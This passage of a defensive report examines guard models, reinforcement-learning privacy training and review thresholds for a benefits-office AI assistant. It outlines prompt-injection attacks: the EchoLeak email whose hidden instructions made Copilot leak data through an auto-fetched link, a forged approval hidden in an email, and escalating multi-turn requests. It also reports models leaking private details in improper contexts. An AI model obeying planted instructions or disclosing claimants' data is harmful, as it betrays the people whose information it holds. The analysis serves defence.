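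The agent would choose cleaning in some cases where it would otherwise choose another action. When the suspicious passage is easy to separate from the rest, as in the late-payment email, cleaning does little harm and the caseworker still gets the claimant's question answered. Its expected loss depends on how often the cleaned message still contains working instructions and how often cleaning removes something the caseworker needed.

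These thresholds apply to the probability that a request is an attack, which is very different from a detector's accuracy. Suppose a department handles 100,000 requests a day and 20 of them are attacks. A detector that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests will catch 19 attacks and raise about 1,000 false alarms. A flagged request then has about a 1.9% chance (19 in 1,019) of being an attack.

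Under the thresholds above, and assuming perfect reviewers, a flag is enough to justify a review but far from enough to justify a block. Blocking every flagged request would carry a penalty of about 11,000 points a day, with 10,000 for the harmless requests and 1,000 for the missed attack. Referring them all to reviewers would reduce the penalty to about 3,000. The penalty would be 20,000 for allowing every request and 200,000 for sending every request to a person. A flag would justify blocking on its own only if the detector raised fewer than five false alarms a day, a false positive rate of about 1 in 21,000.

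The least demanding of these options still needs staff. Its 1,019 daily reviews would take about 34 hours of work at two minutes each, and Patil expects a delay of 2 to 15 minutes when a case is referred to a person. A system that gives each request a probability of being an attack, instead of a yes-or-no flag, could cut the workload by ranking requests. The probabilities would need to be well calibrated, meaning that about 2% of the requests scored at 2% are attacks. Checking the calibration would take a long time with only 20 attacks a day.

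### When ordinary classification is enough

None of these calculations requires reinforcement learning. If the agent's action on one request has no effect on later requests, and past requests are correctly labelled, the problem is *cost-sensitive classification*. A designer can train a classifier on the labelled requests to estimate p, then apply the thresholds. This system is also easier to adjust. If the department raises the penalty for a wrong block from 10 to 20, it only has to change the thresholds, whereas a policy trained on the old rewards would need retraining.

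Abuda and Dumdumaya (2025), in *Hybrid Structure Query Language Injection (SQLi) Detection Using Deep Q-Networks*, applied reinforcement learning to a similar problem, detecting SQL injection. SQL is the language that programs use to query databases, and in SQL injection an attacker types database commands into a field meant for ordinary text, such as a name. The researchers trained an agent on 30,919 labelled queries. The agent classified one query at a time as safe or malicious, earning 1 point for a correct answer and losing 1 for a wrong one.

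A deep Q-network is a neural network that estimates the total reward that will follow each possible action. In the standard method, it learns to make its estimate Q for taking action a in state s match

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the actions available there. The second term is what distinguishes reinforcement learning from classification, because it gives the agent a reason to care about where its action leads. In this study, the next query arrives regardless of how the agent labelled the last one. The expected future reward is therefore the same for both labels. It can't help the agent choose between them, and the random variation in upcoming queries adds noise to training.

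The agent's accuracy peaked at 82% and settled between 65% and 73% over 2,000 training episodes. A program that always answered "safe" would have scored 63.2%, the share of queries that were safe. Abuda and Dumdumaya set aside a fifth of the data for testing, but the accuracy they report comes from the training episodes. These results do not support their conclusion that the agent generalises well and is suitable for real-time use.

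Ordinary classifiers do far better on what appears to be the same public dataset, with the same number of queries and proportion of attacks. Musoke, Badii and Ashlam (2026), in *Enhancing Web Application Firewalls with Machine Learning for SQL Injection Detection*, report 98.82% for logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, which adds up a weight for each word in the query. Their best systems reached about 99.8%, and the one they recommend made 12 errors in 6,184 test queries.

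Reinforcement learning is probably not the only reason for the gap. Abuda and Dumdumaya removed special characters from the queries, although SQL injections often depend on punctuation such as quotation marks. Musoke and colleagues kept those characters. A better-prepared deep Q-network might have scored much higher, but it would still have been solving a classification problem indirectly.

### When actions have later consequences

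The usual argument for treating the gateway's job as sequential is that an attack can span several turns. A user might ask a benefits chatbot how identity checks work, then which documents staff accept, then what happens when a document is missing, and finally how to claim in someone else's name. A guard that checks each message separately may allow every step.

But an attack that unfolds over time does not by itself require reinforcement learning. A classifier can take the whole conversation as input, and fixed rules can add up risk across messages. CivicShield's layers, which use no learned policy, caught the gradual-escalation attacks after an average of 4.8 messages out of 11.6, before the harmful request arrived. Reinforcement learning becomes useful when the gateway's own actions change what happens later.

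Stored text is an example, because an injection in an agent's database can persist across user sessions, as Help Net Security reports. Suppose an incoming email has a 0.1% probability of carrying an attack. With the costs above, allowing it has an expected cost of 1 and reviewing it costs 2, so the gateway should allow it. Now suppose the assistant also saves the email, and three later conversations retrieve it. If a successful attack causes the same loss each time, the expected cost of allowing the email rises to 4, so the gateway should review it. The attack probability below which the gateway should allow the email falls from 0.2% to 0.05%.

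If a designer knows that saved emails carry this extra risk, setting a lower threshold for them is enough. The case for a learned policy is stronger when nobody knows in advance which actions lead to later harm, or when the effects interact. For example, if a team can review 500 cases a day, referring a doubtful request in the morning may leave no time for a worse one in the afternoon, so the value of a referral depends on what arrives later. Attackers may also change their approach after a block. An agent trained in a realistic simulation could learn to account for these effects, though reviewing the riskiest cases first might work nearly as well.

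Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) make the fullest argument for the sequential approach in *From Refusal to Recovery*. They object that designers train ordinary guardrails on labels for text rather than on the consequences that matter, such as lost money or a breach of privacy. They also object that these guardrails can only refuse, which may be dangerous when things are already going wrong. For example, a driving agent that refuses to steer as it approaches an obstacle will hit it.

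Their guardrail uses a different objective from the usual sum of rewards. A margin function ℓ measures how far the current state is from failure and turns negative once failure occurs. For a shopping agent, ℓ might be the user's bank balance minus the amount needed for living costs. The value of a state is

V = max over policies of (min over time of ℓ)

V is the smallest margin the agent will have from now on if it does everything it can to avoid failure. If V is negative, failure is already unavoidable. If rewards were summed instead, many well-handled requests could outweigh one disaster. For example, margins of 5, 4, −1 and 6 add up to 14, but their minimum is −1, which counts as a failure.

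Pandya and colleagues used a variant of deep Q-learning to train a monitor and a fallback policy together. The monitor predicts the smallest safety margin that will follow a proposed action, and the fallback policy supplies a safer action when that prediction is zero or below. Together they form a guardrail that can work with different agents without access to their weights. In simulated driving, online commerce and driver assistance, it identified unsafe behaviour more accurately than guardrails trained on text labels, without reducing task performance.

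The researchers did not test it against prompt injection or on government work, and adapting it would not be simple. A bank balance falls gradually, so the monitor can learn that trouble is near, but an address is either disclosed or not, and it is hard to tell how close a conversation is to disclosing it. The office would also need a simulator that detects every leak. The idea of a fallback would be easier to adapt. A gateway could remove the other claimant's address from the reply to the late-payment email and hold the draft for the caseworker to approve, instead of refusing to answer.

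### Blocked requests leave no outcome

An agent that keeps learning in service faces a further difficulty, because its own decisions determine what it can learn from. In *WebAgentGuard* (2026), for example, when the guard rejects an action, the task ends unless a person authorises the action. If the task ends, the guard cannot tell whether it prevented harm or stopped a legitimate task, because nothing further happens in either case.

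A gateway agent in the benefits office would have the same problem. Suppose its training data included many attacks written in poor English, and it now blocks most messages from claimants who are not native speakers. No leak follows those blocks, so the agent receives no evidence that its policy is wrong. If its designers treat the absence of a leak as success, each wrong block will also count as a success. A bank predicting defaults has a similar problem, because it never finds out whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid.

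Allowed requests are more informative, but the records will show a successful attack as a harmless request until someone discovers the leak. The agent therefore learns late, or wrongly, about the attacks it missed. It learns about its false alarms only if someone complains, so claimants who give up after a refusal will not appear in the data. Attackers may also deliberately supply misleading feedback.

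Reinforcement-learning agents usually discover mistakes by exploring, which means occasionally taking an action that looks inferior. In the department with 100,000 requests a day, letting a flagged request through to explore would have an expected cost of almost 19, because 1.9% of flagged requests are attacks and each missed attack costs 1,000. Sending the request to a reviewer costs 2 and immediately produces a label for training. Review therefore lets the agent learn safely, which makes it more valuable than its effect on the single request suggests.

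If the department blocks flagged requests by default, it can review a random sample of them. A 5% sample would mean about 51 reviews a day. Because the sample is random, each reviewed request can represent 20 blocked ones, which gives an unbiased estimate of how many blocks were wrong. Reviewers would quickly find that nearly all the blocks were wrong, but they would learn about attacks much more slowly, since the sample would contain on average just one a day. Learning the differences between kinds of attack from these reviews would take months, during which the attacks could change.

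The department also needs to review some requests that the detector did not flag, to find out what it misses. Random sampling is nearly useless for this. With one missed attack among roughly 99,000 unflagged requests, a reviewer who checked 100 a day would expect to find one about every two and a half years. Complaints, audits of sensitive records and deliberate test attacks are more practical ways to find missed attacks.

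Accurate feedback can still make a guard worse. *VEPA* (2026) describes a guard that updates a set of formal rules as reports of its errors arrive. A rule added to fix one mistake can reverse decisions the guard previously got right, so the update is also designed to preserve those decisions. Updating a neural policy carries a similar risk, and the changes are harder to inspect than a new rule.

Developers can avoid much of this by training the guard on labelled attacks before deployment and not updating it afterwards. The labels give the correct answer whether the guard blocks or allows a request, so researchers can train it with reinforcement learning without waiting for real attacks to succeed.

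## Guard models trained by reinforcement learning

Developers have usually trained guard models on large sets of prompts and replies, labelled according to a fixed list of harms. Google's ShieldGemma, for example, covers dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material. *RSafe* (Zheng, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks how to live unnoticed and rent-free in an abandoned ski lodge. ShieldGemma classified the request as safe because none of its four categories covers planning a crime. A government office would often face this problem because many of its usage rules are specific to the office and they change.

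### RSafe

RSafe is a guard model that writes out an analysis before it gives a verdict. It judges either a user's prompt or a prompt together with the protected model's reply. Training on each example has four steps:

1. The guard receives the text, a list of harm categories, and an instruction to analyse the text step by step before answering "safe" or "unsafe".
2. It generates several answers, each with its own analysis and verdict.
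3. A short program checks the format of each answer and compares the verdict with the correct label.
4. GRPO updates the guard's weights from the resulting rewards.

The reward for each answer is

ρ = αf + (1 − α)c

where f is 1 if the answer has the required format, c is 1 if it also has the correct verdict, and α sets the balance between them. Suppose α is 0.1 and the guard generates three answers. One is correct, one is well formed but wrong, and one is malformed. Their rewards are 1, 0.1 and 0, with an average of 0.37, so their advantages are +0.63, −0.27 and −0.37. (RSafe's version of GRPO subtracts the average but does not divide by the standard deviation.)

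The reward does not depend on the quality of the analysis, so a bad argument that ends in the right verdict earns the full reward. With only two possible verdicts, a guess will often be right. The analysis may still help an official review a decision, but the training does not ensure that the analysis is sound.

Zheng and colleagues trained an open model with 7 billion parameters on about 10,000 public examples from six datasets, three made up of prompts and three of replies. They tested it on other examples from the same datasets and compared it with OpenAI's moderation service, GPT-4o and four open guard models. The table gives F1 scores. F1 is twice the number of harmful texts caught, divided by the sum of that doubled number, the misses and the false alarms. Both kinds of error lower the score from a maximum of 1.

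| Test set | RSafe | RSafe without reinforcement learning | Best of the six other systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat (prompts) | 0.728 | 0.668 | 0.708 |
| OpenAI Moderation (prompts) | 0.764 | 0.758 | 0.796 |
| Aegis (prompts) | 0.849 | 0.819 | 0.835 |
| SafeRLHF (replies) | 0.921 | 0.840 | 0.926 |
| BeaverTails (replies) | 0.832 | 0.717 | 0.873 |
| XSTest (replies) | 0.816 | 0.374 | 0.931 |

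Reinforcement learning improved the score on every set, with much larger gains on replies than on prompts. RSafe came first on only two of the six sets, so its accuracy is better described as competitive than as an advance.

A seventh dataset, WildGuardTest, was a harder test because RSafe had not trained on any of it. It uses a different list of harms, and some of its prompts disguise what they ask for. RSafe scored 0.668 on the disguised prompts, ahead of Llama Guard at 0.609, but 0.845 on the plain ones, behind Llama Guard at 0.872. Both scored 0.772 overall. The test compared RSafe with only three guards and left out GuardReasoner, the other guard in the study that writes an analysis.

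Zheng and colleagues then added WildGuardTest's own list of harms to RSafe's instructions, without retraining, and RSafe's overall score rose to 0.823. Only RSafe received the list, so this is not a fair comparison with the other guards, but it does show that RSafe can use categories added to its instructions after training.

### When the office changes a rule

Suppose the benefits office lets staff send a claimant's case file to the housing department if the claimant has signed a consent form. A caseworker asks the assistant to send the file of a claimant whose signed form is on record, and the assistant sends it. A guard that receives the rule and the record of the session should find no violation.

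On Tuesday the office adds the condition that a supervisor must approve each transfer. Another caseworker makes the same request, again with a signed form but no supervisor's approval. The guard should now report a violation.

We can write the guard's verdict as G(S, x; θ), where S is the list of usage rules, x is the record of the session and θ is the guard's weights. Between Monday and Tuesday, the office changed only S, by editing a sentence, without new labelled examples or a training run. A guard that had learned the old rule through its weights would keep giving Monday's verdict until somebody retrained it.

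Two separate systems, both called AdaGuard, are meant to have this ability, and both papers call the written rules "policies". Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026), at China's National University of Defense Technology and Fudan University, describe one system in *AdaGuard: An Adaptive Guard Model with User-Defined Policies*. They built a dataset of 10,939 training examples, each pairing a list of 1 to 100 rules with the record of a session, usually an agent's requests, tool calls and results. Some examples keep the session the same and change a rule, as in the Monday and Tuesday example above, while others keep the rules and change what the agent did. Still others reorder or renumber the rules so that the guard cannot learn, say, that rule 4 is usually the one broken.

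The guard writes a short analysis and then lists every rule the agent broke. A reward for a simple yes or no would give full marks to a guard that found one violation and missed another. Feng and colleagues therefore designed a training method, SafePO, that scores the whole list. For a readable answer that names the wrong set of rules, the reward is

R = −0.5 + F_set + 0.25F_seq

F_set is the F1 score of the listed rules against the correct ones, and F_seq is a similar score that also takes their order into account. If the agent broke rules 3 and 7 and the guard lists only rule 3, both scores are 2/3 and R is 0.33. Other answers to the same case would earn:

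| Rules the guard lists | Reward |
|---|---|
| 3, 7 | 1 |
| 7, 3 (right rules, wrong order) | 0.875 |
| 3, 5, 7 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.33 |
| None | −0.5 |
| A rule that is not in the office's list | −1 |

SafePO also corrects for the length of the analysis. If every token counted equally, a ten-token verdict after a 300-token analysis would receive about 3% of the training signal. SafePO gives the verdict two-thirds of the signal and the analysis one-third, whatever their lengths. A separate network predicts the reward as the answer progresses, and SafePO uses changes in that prediction to shift weight among the tokens within each part.

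The largest version of AdaGuard, with 8 billion parameters, gave the right yes-or-no verdict on 89.5% of its own team's 1,000 test cases and named exactly the right rules in 77.1%. On the same cases, the general-purpose model GPT-5.2 got 76.1% of verdicts right, and DynaGuard, an earlier guard that accepts user-written rules, got at most 67.3%. On DynaBench, a test from the team behind DynaGuard, AdaGuard scored 76.8%, below DynaGuard at 80.1% and GPT-5.2 at 83.1%. Each guard did better on its own team's test, which suggests that part of AdaGuard's lead on the first test came from familiarity with the style of the cases.

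The published precision and recall imply that AdaGuard also had a higher false-alarm rate on DynaBench, where it wrongly flagged 59 of 276 compliant cases (21%), compared with 16 of 500 (3.2%) on its own test. An office that writes its own rules should probably plan for a rate closer to 21% until it has run its own test. Feng and colleagues do not report AdaGuard's latency.

Reinforcement learning seems to have contributed little to these results. Supervised training alone brought the largest model to 88.4% on the team's own test and 74.8% on DynaBench, and SafePO then added 1.1 and 2.0 percentage points. The 4-billion-parameter model got slightly worse on both tests after SafePO. Feng and colleagues ran each evaluation once and changed the evaluation software between the two stages, so even the direction of these small changes is uncertain.

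### Deciding when to write an analysis

Analysing every rule is slow when an office has dozens of rules, most of them irrelevant to the message. Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026), at the bank Capital One, built the other system, described in *AdaGuard: Enhancing Safety and Policy Compliance with Reasoning-Enabled LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*. It checks a user's message against each rule separately and can decide for each one whether to write an analysis before the verdict.

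To teach this choice, the researchers first identified the hard cases. They had three language models each judge every pairing of a message and a rule 32 times. They labelled a pairing as hard if any model gave its most common verdict in fewer than 85% of its attempts.

Supervised training on these labels did not produce the behaviour they wanted. One of their two models, a small version of Google's Gemma, had analysed 22% of the rules before training and afterwards analysed only 0.4%. Reinforcement learning brought the share back up to 32%. Whenever the guard wrote an analysis during this stage, the training program also had it judge the same rule without one. The reward depended on what difference the analysis had made:

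- 1.5 if it corrected a wrong verdict
- 1 if the verdict was right either way and the case was hard, or 0.8 if the case was easy
- −0.75 if the verdict was wrong either way
- −1.25 if it turned a right verdict into a wrong one

A larger language model also graded the analysis, and its grade could raise or lower this reward. A good grade could not raise the reward for an unnecessary analysis, because the guard might otherwise have learned to write polished explanations of obvious cases. A separate reward penalised the guard for skipping the analysis on hard cases. When the researchers removed the with-and-without comparison, the guard soon analysed nearly every rule.

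Reinforcement learning improved accuracy more here than in the SafePO study. The Gemma model's F1 score for individual rules, on a scale of 0 to 100, was 74.8 before training, 76.5 after supervised training and 80.1 after reinforcement learning. A weaker model from Nvidia scored 26.8, 46.3 and 64.5 at the same stages. By the end of training, the Gemma model's written analysis corrected a wrong verdict on about 23% of the rules it analysed, but made a right one wrong on about 17%.

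Kazemi Rad and colleagues compared three ways of running the finished Gemma guard:

| Mode | Average delay | Tokens written | F1, new rules | F1, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 2.6 s | 116 | 86.6 | 89.3 |
| Analysis of every rule | 11.6 s | 1,069 | 88.2 | 89.7 |
| Guard decides | 7.5 s | 669 | 88.2 | 90.3 |

Letting the guard decide how much analysis to do matched the accuracy of a full analysis in about two-thirds of the time. It took almost three times as long as no analysis and scored 1 to 1.6 points higher. A seven-second wait might be acceptable before an assistant sends a case file, but it would be hard to justify for every message to a public chatbot. The F1 scores combine false alarms with missed violations, so an office could not use them to work out how many harmless requests the guard would flag.

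The "new rules" may also be similar to rules the guard saw in training. The researchers sorted the harm categories into 20 groups of related topics and held out one category from each group, so related categories stayed in the training data. A rule about the housing department's access to case files could differ much more from anything the guard had seen. Language models also wrote the test's rules and most of its labels, and the researchers name a test on rules from a real deployment as the next step.

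### A guard refined from production errors

Uber already uses a guard with written rules to check live traffic. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which gives each of the company's customer-facing agents a list of permitted kinds of request and reply and a list of forbidden ones. An open Qwen model receives the lists with each message and outputs a single token that means allow or block. It checks the user's message before the agent acts and the agent's reply before the user sees it.

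The guard improves when people edit these lists:

1. A stronger language model judges a sample of production messages without access to the guard's decisions.
2. People examine the cases where the two disagree, along with some where they agree, and decide which decisions were errors.
3. Separate software groups the errors and proposes changes to a draft copy of the lists.
4. The team tests the draft on clear-cut cases, attacks and production messages that played no part in the proposal.
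5. If the draft passes and a reviewer approves it, it runs alongside the live version without affecting users, then on a limited share of traffic, and finally everywhere. The team can restore the old lists if something goes wrong.

This process uses no reinforcement learning and does not change the classifier's weights. Pal and colleagues also tried fine-tuning a classifier on examples from particular agents. It did well on those agents but worse on new agents and changed rules, and it would have needed periodic retraining.

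The process also partly protects against misleading feedback, which is a risk for an agent that learns while deployed. No production message changes the live lists automatically, and the team limits how many examples it takes from any one source.

To test the guard, Pal and colleagues wrote a benchmark of 2,180 messages for agents handling office work, chat, banking and travel. With only a general description of each agent, the classifier labelled 85.7% of messages correctly, excluding those that mixed permitted and forbidden requests. With a list of permitted requests, revised once after a study of the errors, its accuracy rose to 95.9%. Most of the gain came from harmless requests outside the agent's job, such as asking a banking agent to book a flight. The guard caught 57.3% of these with the description and 93.5% with the revised list, while the false positive rate stayed below 4%. However,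 the benchmark's labels came from the same list of permitted requests that the guard enforces, which favours this design.

Uber reports that in production the guard wrongly blocks fewer than 1% of legitimate messages and allows fewer than 2% of those it should stop. These are the company's own figures, and it doesn't give the counts behind them. The system also rejects messages above a length limit, which make up about 2.1% of production traffic. That limit would be a nuisance in a benefits office where people paste in long letters.

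The guard is fast because it writes only one token. In a load test on a single accelerator chip, 90% of calls took at most 61 milliseconds, excluding network delays. That is more than a hundred times faster than Capital One's guard in the mode where it decides when to write an analysis, though the hardware and tasks were different.

Pal and colleagues designed the guard to stop users who attack the agent directly. They exclude indirect prompt injection, and the guard does not inspect the tool calls an agent makes between the user's request and the final reply. In the benefits-office case, the caseworker's request to answer the morning's messages would pass the guard. If the assistant sent its emails through a tool, the other claimant's address would have gone out before the guard checked the final reply.

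### New rules and new attacks

Suppose that on Wednesday an outsider emails the benefits office, asking it to send a case file to the housing department. A hidden paragraph in the email imitates an entry from the office's own system and falsely records a supervisor's approval. The guard has Tuesday's rule, which already forbids the transfer, but it treats the entry as genuine and reports no violation.

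In the earlier notation, S is correct and the guard has misjudged x. Rewriting the rule to require approval more firmly would not help, because the guard already treats the forged approval as real. The office could retrain the guard on examples of forged approvals, which changes θ, or take approvals only from a database that outsiders cannot write to, much as *LEANGUARD* relies on trusted evidence. Feng and colleagues move towards this second approach by placing the rules in the system prompt and the session record in a section marked as untrusted, but the guard still has to judge which statements in that section are true.

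RSafe's results on WildGuardTest help separate the two kinds of adaptation. When the guard received the correct list of harms, its F1 score rose from 0.845 to 0.899 on plain prompts and from 0.668 to 0.717 on disguised ones. Knowing the rules raised both scores by about 0.05, but disguise still lowered F1 by about 0.18. The comparison is approximate because F1 also depends on how many harmful prompts each group contains.

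An office can sometimes respond to a new attack by writing a rule that describes it, but only after somebody has noticed the attack. Uber does this with a list of forbidden requests, shared by all its agents, that includes known kinds of attack. In the benchmark, adding a list of forbidden requests to the revised list of permitted requests raised the share of attacks caught from 97.0% to 99.2%, but raised the false positive rate from 3.6% to 8.2%.

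All four systems keep their weights fixed after deployment, and none of the papers reports a test against an adaptive attack. RSafe's disguised prompts came from a fixed public dataset. Capital One's researchers disguised about 31,000 inputs in advance with several standard methods, and say they have not fully tested the guard against malicious or badly written rules. Uber's researchers built their attacks mostly from templates, partly because the language model they used to write test messages refused to write attacks. Feng and colleagues measured compliance with rules and did not report a separate result for attacks.

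A written analysis could also help attackers adapt. Kazemi Rad and colleagues warn that attackers could study the explanations to work out what the guard blocks and what it allows. An office could reduce this risk by showing users only the decision and keeping the analysis for its auditors.

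## Preventing disclosure of sensitive data

A guard model can stop a reply that contains a claimant's address, but the protected model may keep writing such replies. Several research teams have tried to train the protected model itself to judge what it should disclose. A list of secret items would not be enough, because a benefits office has to pass addresses every day to the people who need them.

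### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed *contextual integrity*, a theory that treats privacy as the appropriate flow of information rather than as secrecy. Whether a flow is appropriate depends on the sender, the recipient, the subject, the kind of information and the "transmission principle", which covers the purpose and terms of the exchange.

The case officer handling a claim and a contractor who maintains the payment software might both ask the benefits office's assistant about the same claimant.

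| | Case officer | Contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The office's assistant | The office's assistant |
| Subject | The claimant | The claimant |
| Information | Home address | Home address |
| Purpose and terms | To post a decision letter, as the job requires | To trace a failed payment, under a contract that covers payment data only |
| Is disclosure proper? | Yes | No |

A filter that searches outgoing messages for addresses would treat these two replies alike. To tell them apart, the assistant needs reliable facts about the request. It could look up the recipient's role in a staff directory, but it often has only the user's word for the purpose of the request. A caseworker who wants a former partner's address can claim to be posting a letter.

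Language models often get such decisions wrong even when nobody is trying to deceive them. *Loyal Agents* (2026) cites a 2024 benchmark in which GPT-4 revealed private information in inappropriate contexts 39% of the time.

### A reward for proper disclosure

Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, describe a training method called CI-RL. The team, from Purdue University, Microsoft and the National University of Singapore, built its training cases in three stages:

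1. Random selection supplied a setting, such as email or chat, a domain, such as healthcare or government, and one of three principles: confidentiality, proportionality or consent.
2. GPT-4 turned each selection into an outline with a task, a sender, a recipient and a subject. It also listed the kinds of information that the task required and those that the principle restricted.
3. GPT-4 then wrote the full case, with names, values and a conversation. The required and restricted details appeared together without labels, and GPT-4 separately recorded keywords for scoring.

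This produced 729 cases, of which 590 were for training, 66 for choosing the best version of each model and 73 for testing. The protected model had to assess each detail in writing and then produce its reply. A program searched the reply for the keywords and calculated

R = (required details present / all required details) − (restricted details present / all restricted details)

A reply in the wrong format earned −1. GRPO then adjusted the model's weights.

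Suppose the contractor needs two details, the payment reference and the date, while the address and three other details are restricted. With one keyword for each detail, the possible rewards include:

| Reply contains | Reward |
|---|---|
| Both required details only | 1 |
| Both required details and the address | 0.75 |
| The payment reference only | 0.5 |
| All six details | 0 |
| None of them | 0 |

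Leaking the address carries a smaller penalty here than forgetting the date, although the office could easily correct a forgotten date and could not undo a leak. The penalty for leaking the address also shrinks as the number of restricted details grows, and would be only 0.05 if there were 20 instead of four. An office with long case files would probably want a fixed penalty for each restricted detail, with higher penalties for the most sensitive ones.

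Keyword matching may also give the full reward to a reply that describes where the claimant lives without using the keywords. The program ignores the written assessment, so a model can repeat restricted details there without penalty. The office would have to keep that text from the recipient.

Lan and colleagues trained six models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. All six improved on the synthetic test. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model withheld every restricted detail in 75% of cases, up from 46.9%, and in 48.4% of cases it also included every required detail, up from 29.7%. Mistral, the best of the six, did both in only 73.4% of cases.

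### Results on PrivacyLens

GPT-4 wrote both the training cases and the synthetic test, so a separate benchmark is more informative. PrivacyLens, which Shao and colleagues published in 2024, takes its privacy norms from existing literature and people recruited online. It gives an agent a long record of messages and tool use, then checks whether the agent's final action, such as sending an email, discloses sensitive information. A language model also grades, from 0 to 3, how well that action serves the user.

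Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* compares each original model with two alternatives. One was instructed to consider contextual integrity before replying, and the other was also trained with reinforcement learning.

| Model | Leakage: original | With instructions | After training | Helpfulness: original | With instructions | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 47.9% | 28.8% | 31.1% | 1.78 | 1.17 | 1.84 |
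| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.3% | 44.8% | 33.7% | 1.99 | 2.13 | 2.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 21.3% | 18.5% | 1.05 | 1.29 | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 52.9% | 42.8% | 33.9% | 2.37 | 2.27 | 2.30 |

Leakage fell by about a third in three of the four models, with little change in helpfulness. The contribution of reinforcement learning varied by model. In the smaller Qwen model, it accounted for about 11 of the 17 percentage points by which leakage fell. For Mistral, the instructions alone cut leakage further but made the model much less helpful, and training reversed that loss.

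Llama's overall leakage rate did not improve. Its original rate was low partly because the model accomplished so little, with a helpfulness score of 1.05. Lan and colleagues found that leakage fell from 38.9% to 29.4% among its helpful replies.

Every PrivacyLens case involves sensitive information, so these rates do not predict leakage in ordinary office email. Even so, a trained model still leaked in up to a third of these cases. Changing the reward had a limited effect. When Lan and colleagues varied the weight of restricted details relative to required ones by a factor of 16, the smaller Qwen model's leakage stayed between 32.3% and 38.5%.

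### Newer methods

*It Takes Two* (2026), from the Korean university KAIST and the company DeepAuto.ai, attributes part of the problem to the single reward, because a score of 0.75 does not show which detail lowered it. The researchers' alternative, SelfCI, uses the same synthetic cases but no reinforcement learning.

SelfCI first has the model explain why each required detail belongs in the reply and why each restricted detail does not. Two copies of the model then act as teachers. One receives the reasons for including details, and the other receives the reasons for withholding them. Training moves the model's own probability for each next word towards a combination of the two:

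target ∝ √(p_include × p_withhold)

If the including teacher gives the first word of the address a probability of 0.2 and the withholding teacher gives it 0.002, the combined value is 0.02 before rescaling. A word therefore gets a high combined value only when both teachers give it a high probability. The model receives feedback on every word instead of one score for the whole reply.

The researchers also reran CI-RL on newer models. Their PrivacyLens leakage rates for four models that do not write out long reasoning by default were:

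| Model | Before training | CI-RL | SelfCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 46.9% | 40.0% | 36.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.0% | 21.3% | 21.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 25.8% | 28.2% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 56.6% | 53.8% | 47.1% |

In the rerun, CI-RL reduced the leakage of Qwen2.5 7B by 7 points, compared with 17 in Microsoft's figures. The rerun used its own training settings, so it is not an exact replication, but it suggests that the original gain depends on the details of the set-up. Leakage was lower with SelfCI than with CI-RL on all four models and on three reasoning models, though the difference was under half a point on two of the reasoning models. With Olmo, neither method lowered the overall leakage rate, but SelfCI raised helpfulness from 1.22 to 2.07.

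The difference was larger on CIMemories, a benchmark for assistants that remember past conversations. It uses invented users with more than 100 personal details each (abstract reproduced in Schneier, 2026, *LLMs and Contextual Integrity*). Disclosing the same detail may be necessary for one task and improper for another. After 48 tasks, the untrained Qwen3 4B model had improperly disclosed about 26% of the details at least once. CI-RL reduced this to about 21% and SelfCI to under 5%. This result matters for a benefits office, where a claimant's file may grow for years.

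Another successor, *PrivAct* (2026), trains agents to preserve contextual privacy, using preferences among outputs from several cooperating models. All these methods change the protected model's weights.

An agency that rents its model could instead use PrivacyChecker, a set of instructions that Microsoft developed for use when a model replies. The instructions direct the model to list each proposed flow of information by its five elements, mark it "allow" or "withhold", and apply any written guidelines. The agency could edit those guidelines without retraining, as it could with a guard model's written rules. PrivacyChecker reduced GPT-4o's leakage on PrivacyLens from 33.1% to 8.3%. This was a larger drop than reinforcement learning achieved on the smaller models, but the models differ too much for a direct comparison.

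Microsoft also connected an agent built on OpenAI's o3 to working tools such as Gmail. With two tools and only a general instruction to be discreet, leakage rose from 17.4% on the fixed benchmark to 24.3% in the live version. With PrivacyChecker, leakage was 7.3% on the fixed benchmark and 6.7% in the live version, but adding a third tool raised the live rate to 16.7%. The fixed benchmark may therefore understate how much the models trained by reinforcement learning would leak in use.

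### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs found that an outsider could extract internal data from it by sending one email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack. The email contained hidden instructions. When an employee later asked Copilot a work question, Copilot retrieved the email together with internal documents. The instructions caused it to put sensitive details into a web link in its answer. The employee's software contacted that link automatically, which sent the details to the attacker's server without anyone clicking.

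According to Aim Labs' *EchoLeak*, the attack could reach any data in Copilot's context, including the chat history, files and messages that Copilot had fetched, and preloaded details such as the names of users and their organisation. Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected.

CVE-2025-32711 is a vulnerability in Microsoft's Copilot that, according to Microsoft, lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network (GCVE, 2025). Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10. The US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, partly because it did not count effects beyond Copilot itself. Three days after the record was published, an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no exploitation.

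Microsoft already had a classifier to detect injected instructions. Reddy and Gujral report that it would have flagged a crude attempt, but this email resembled ordinary business correspondence and got through. Safeguards on links in Copilot's answers and on outside web content also failed. The classifier made the attack harder to write, but once it missed the email, it did not limit which files Copilot could open.

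Microsoft completed the fix on its own servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure in June, and customers did not have to install anything. Reddy and Gujral describe changes that remove certain links and embedded images from incoming outside content, and reported options to keep Copilot from using external communications in some contexts. Having the assistant ignore outside email would block this route, but a benefits office could hardly do that with an assistant whose job is to answer claimants.

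### Three causes of leakage

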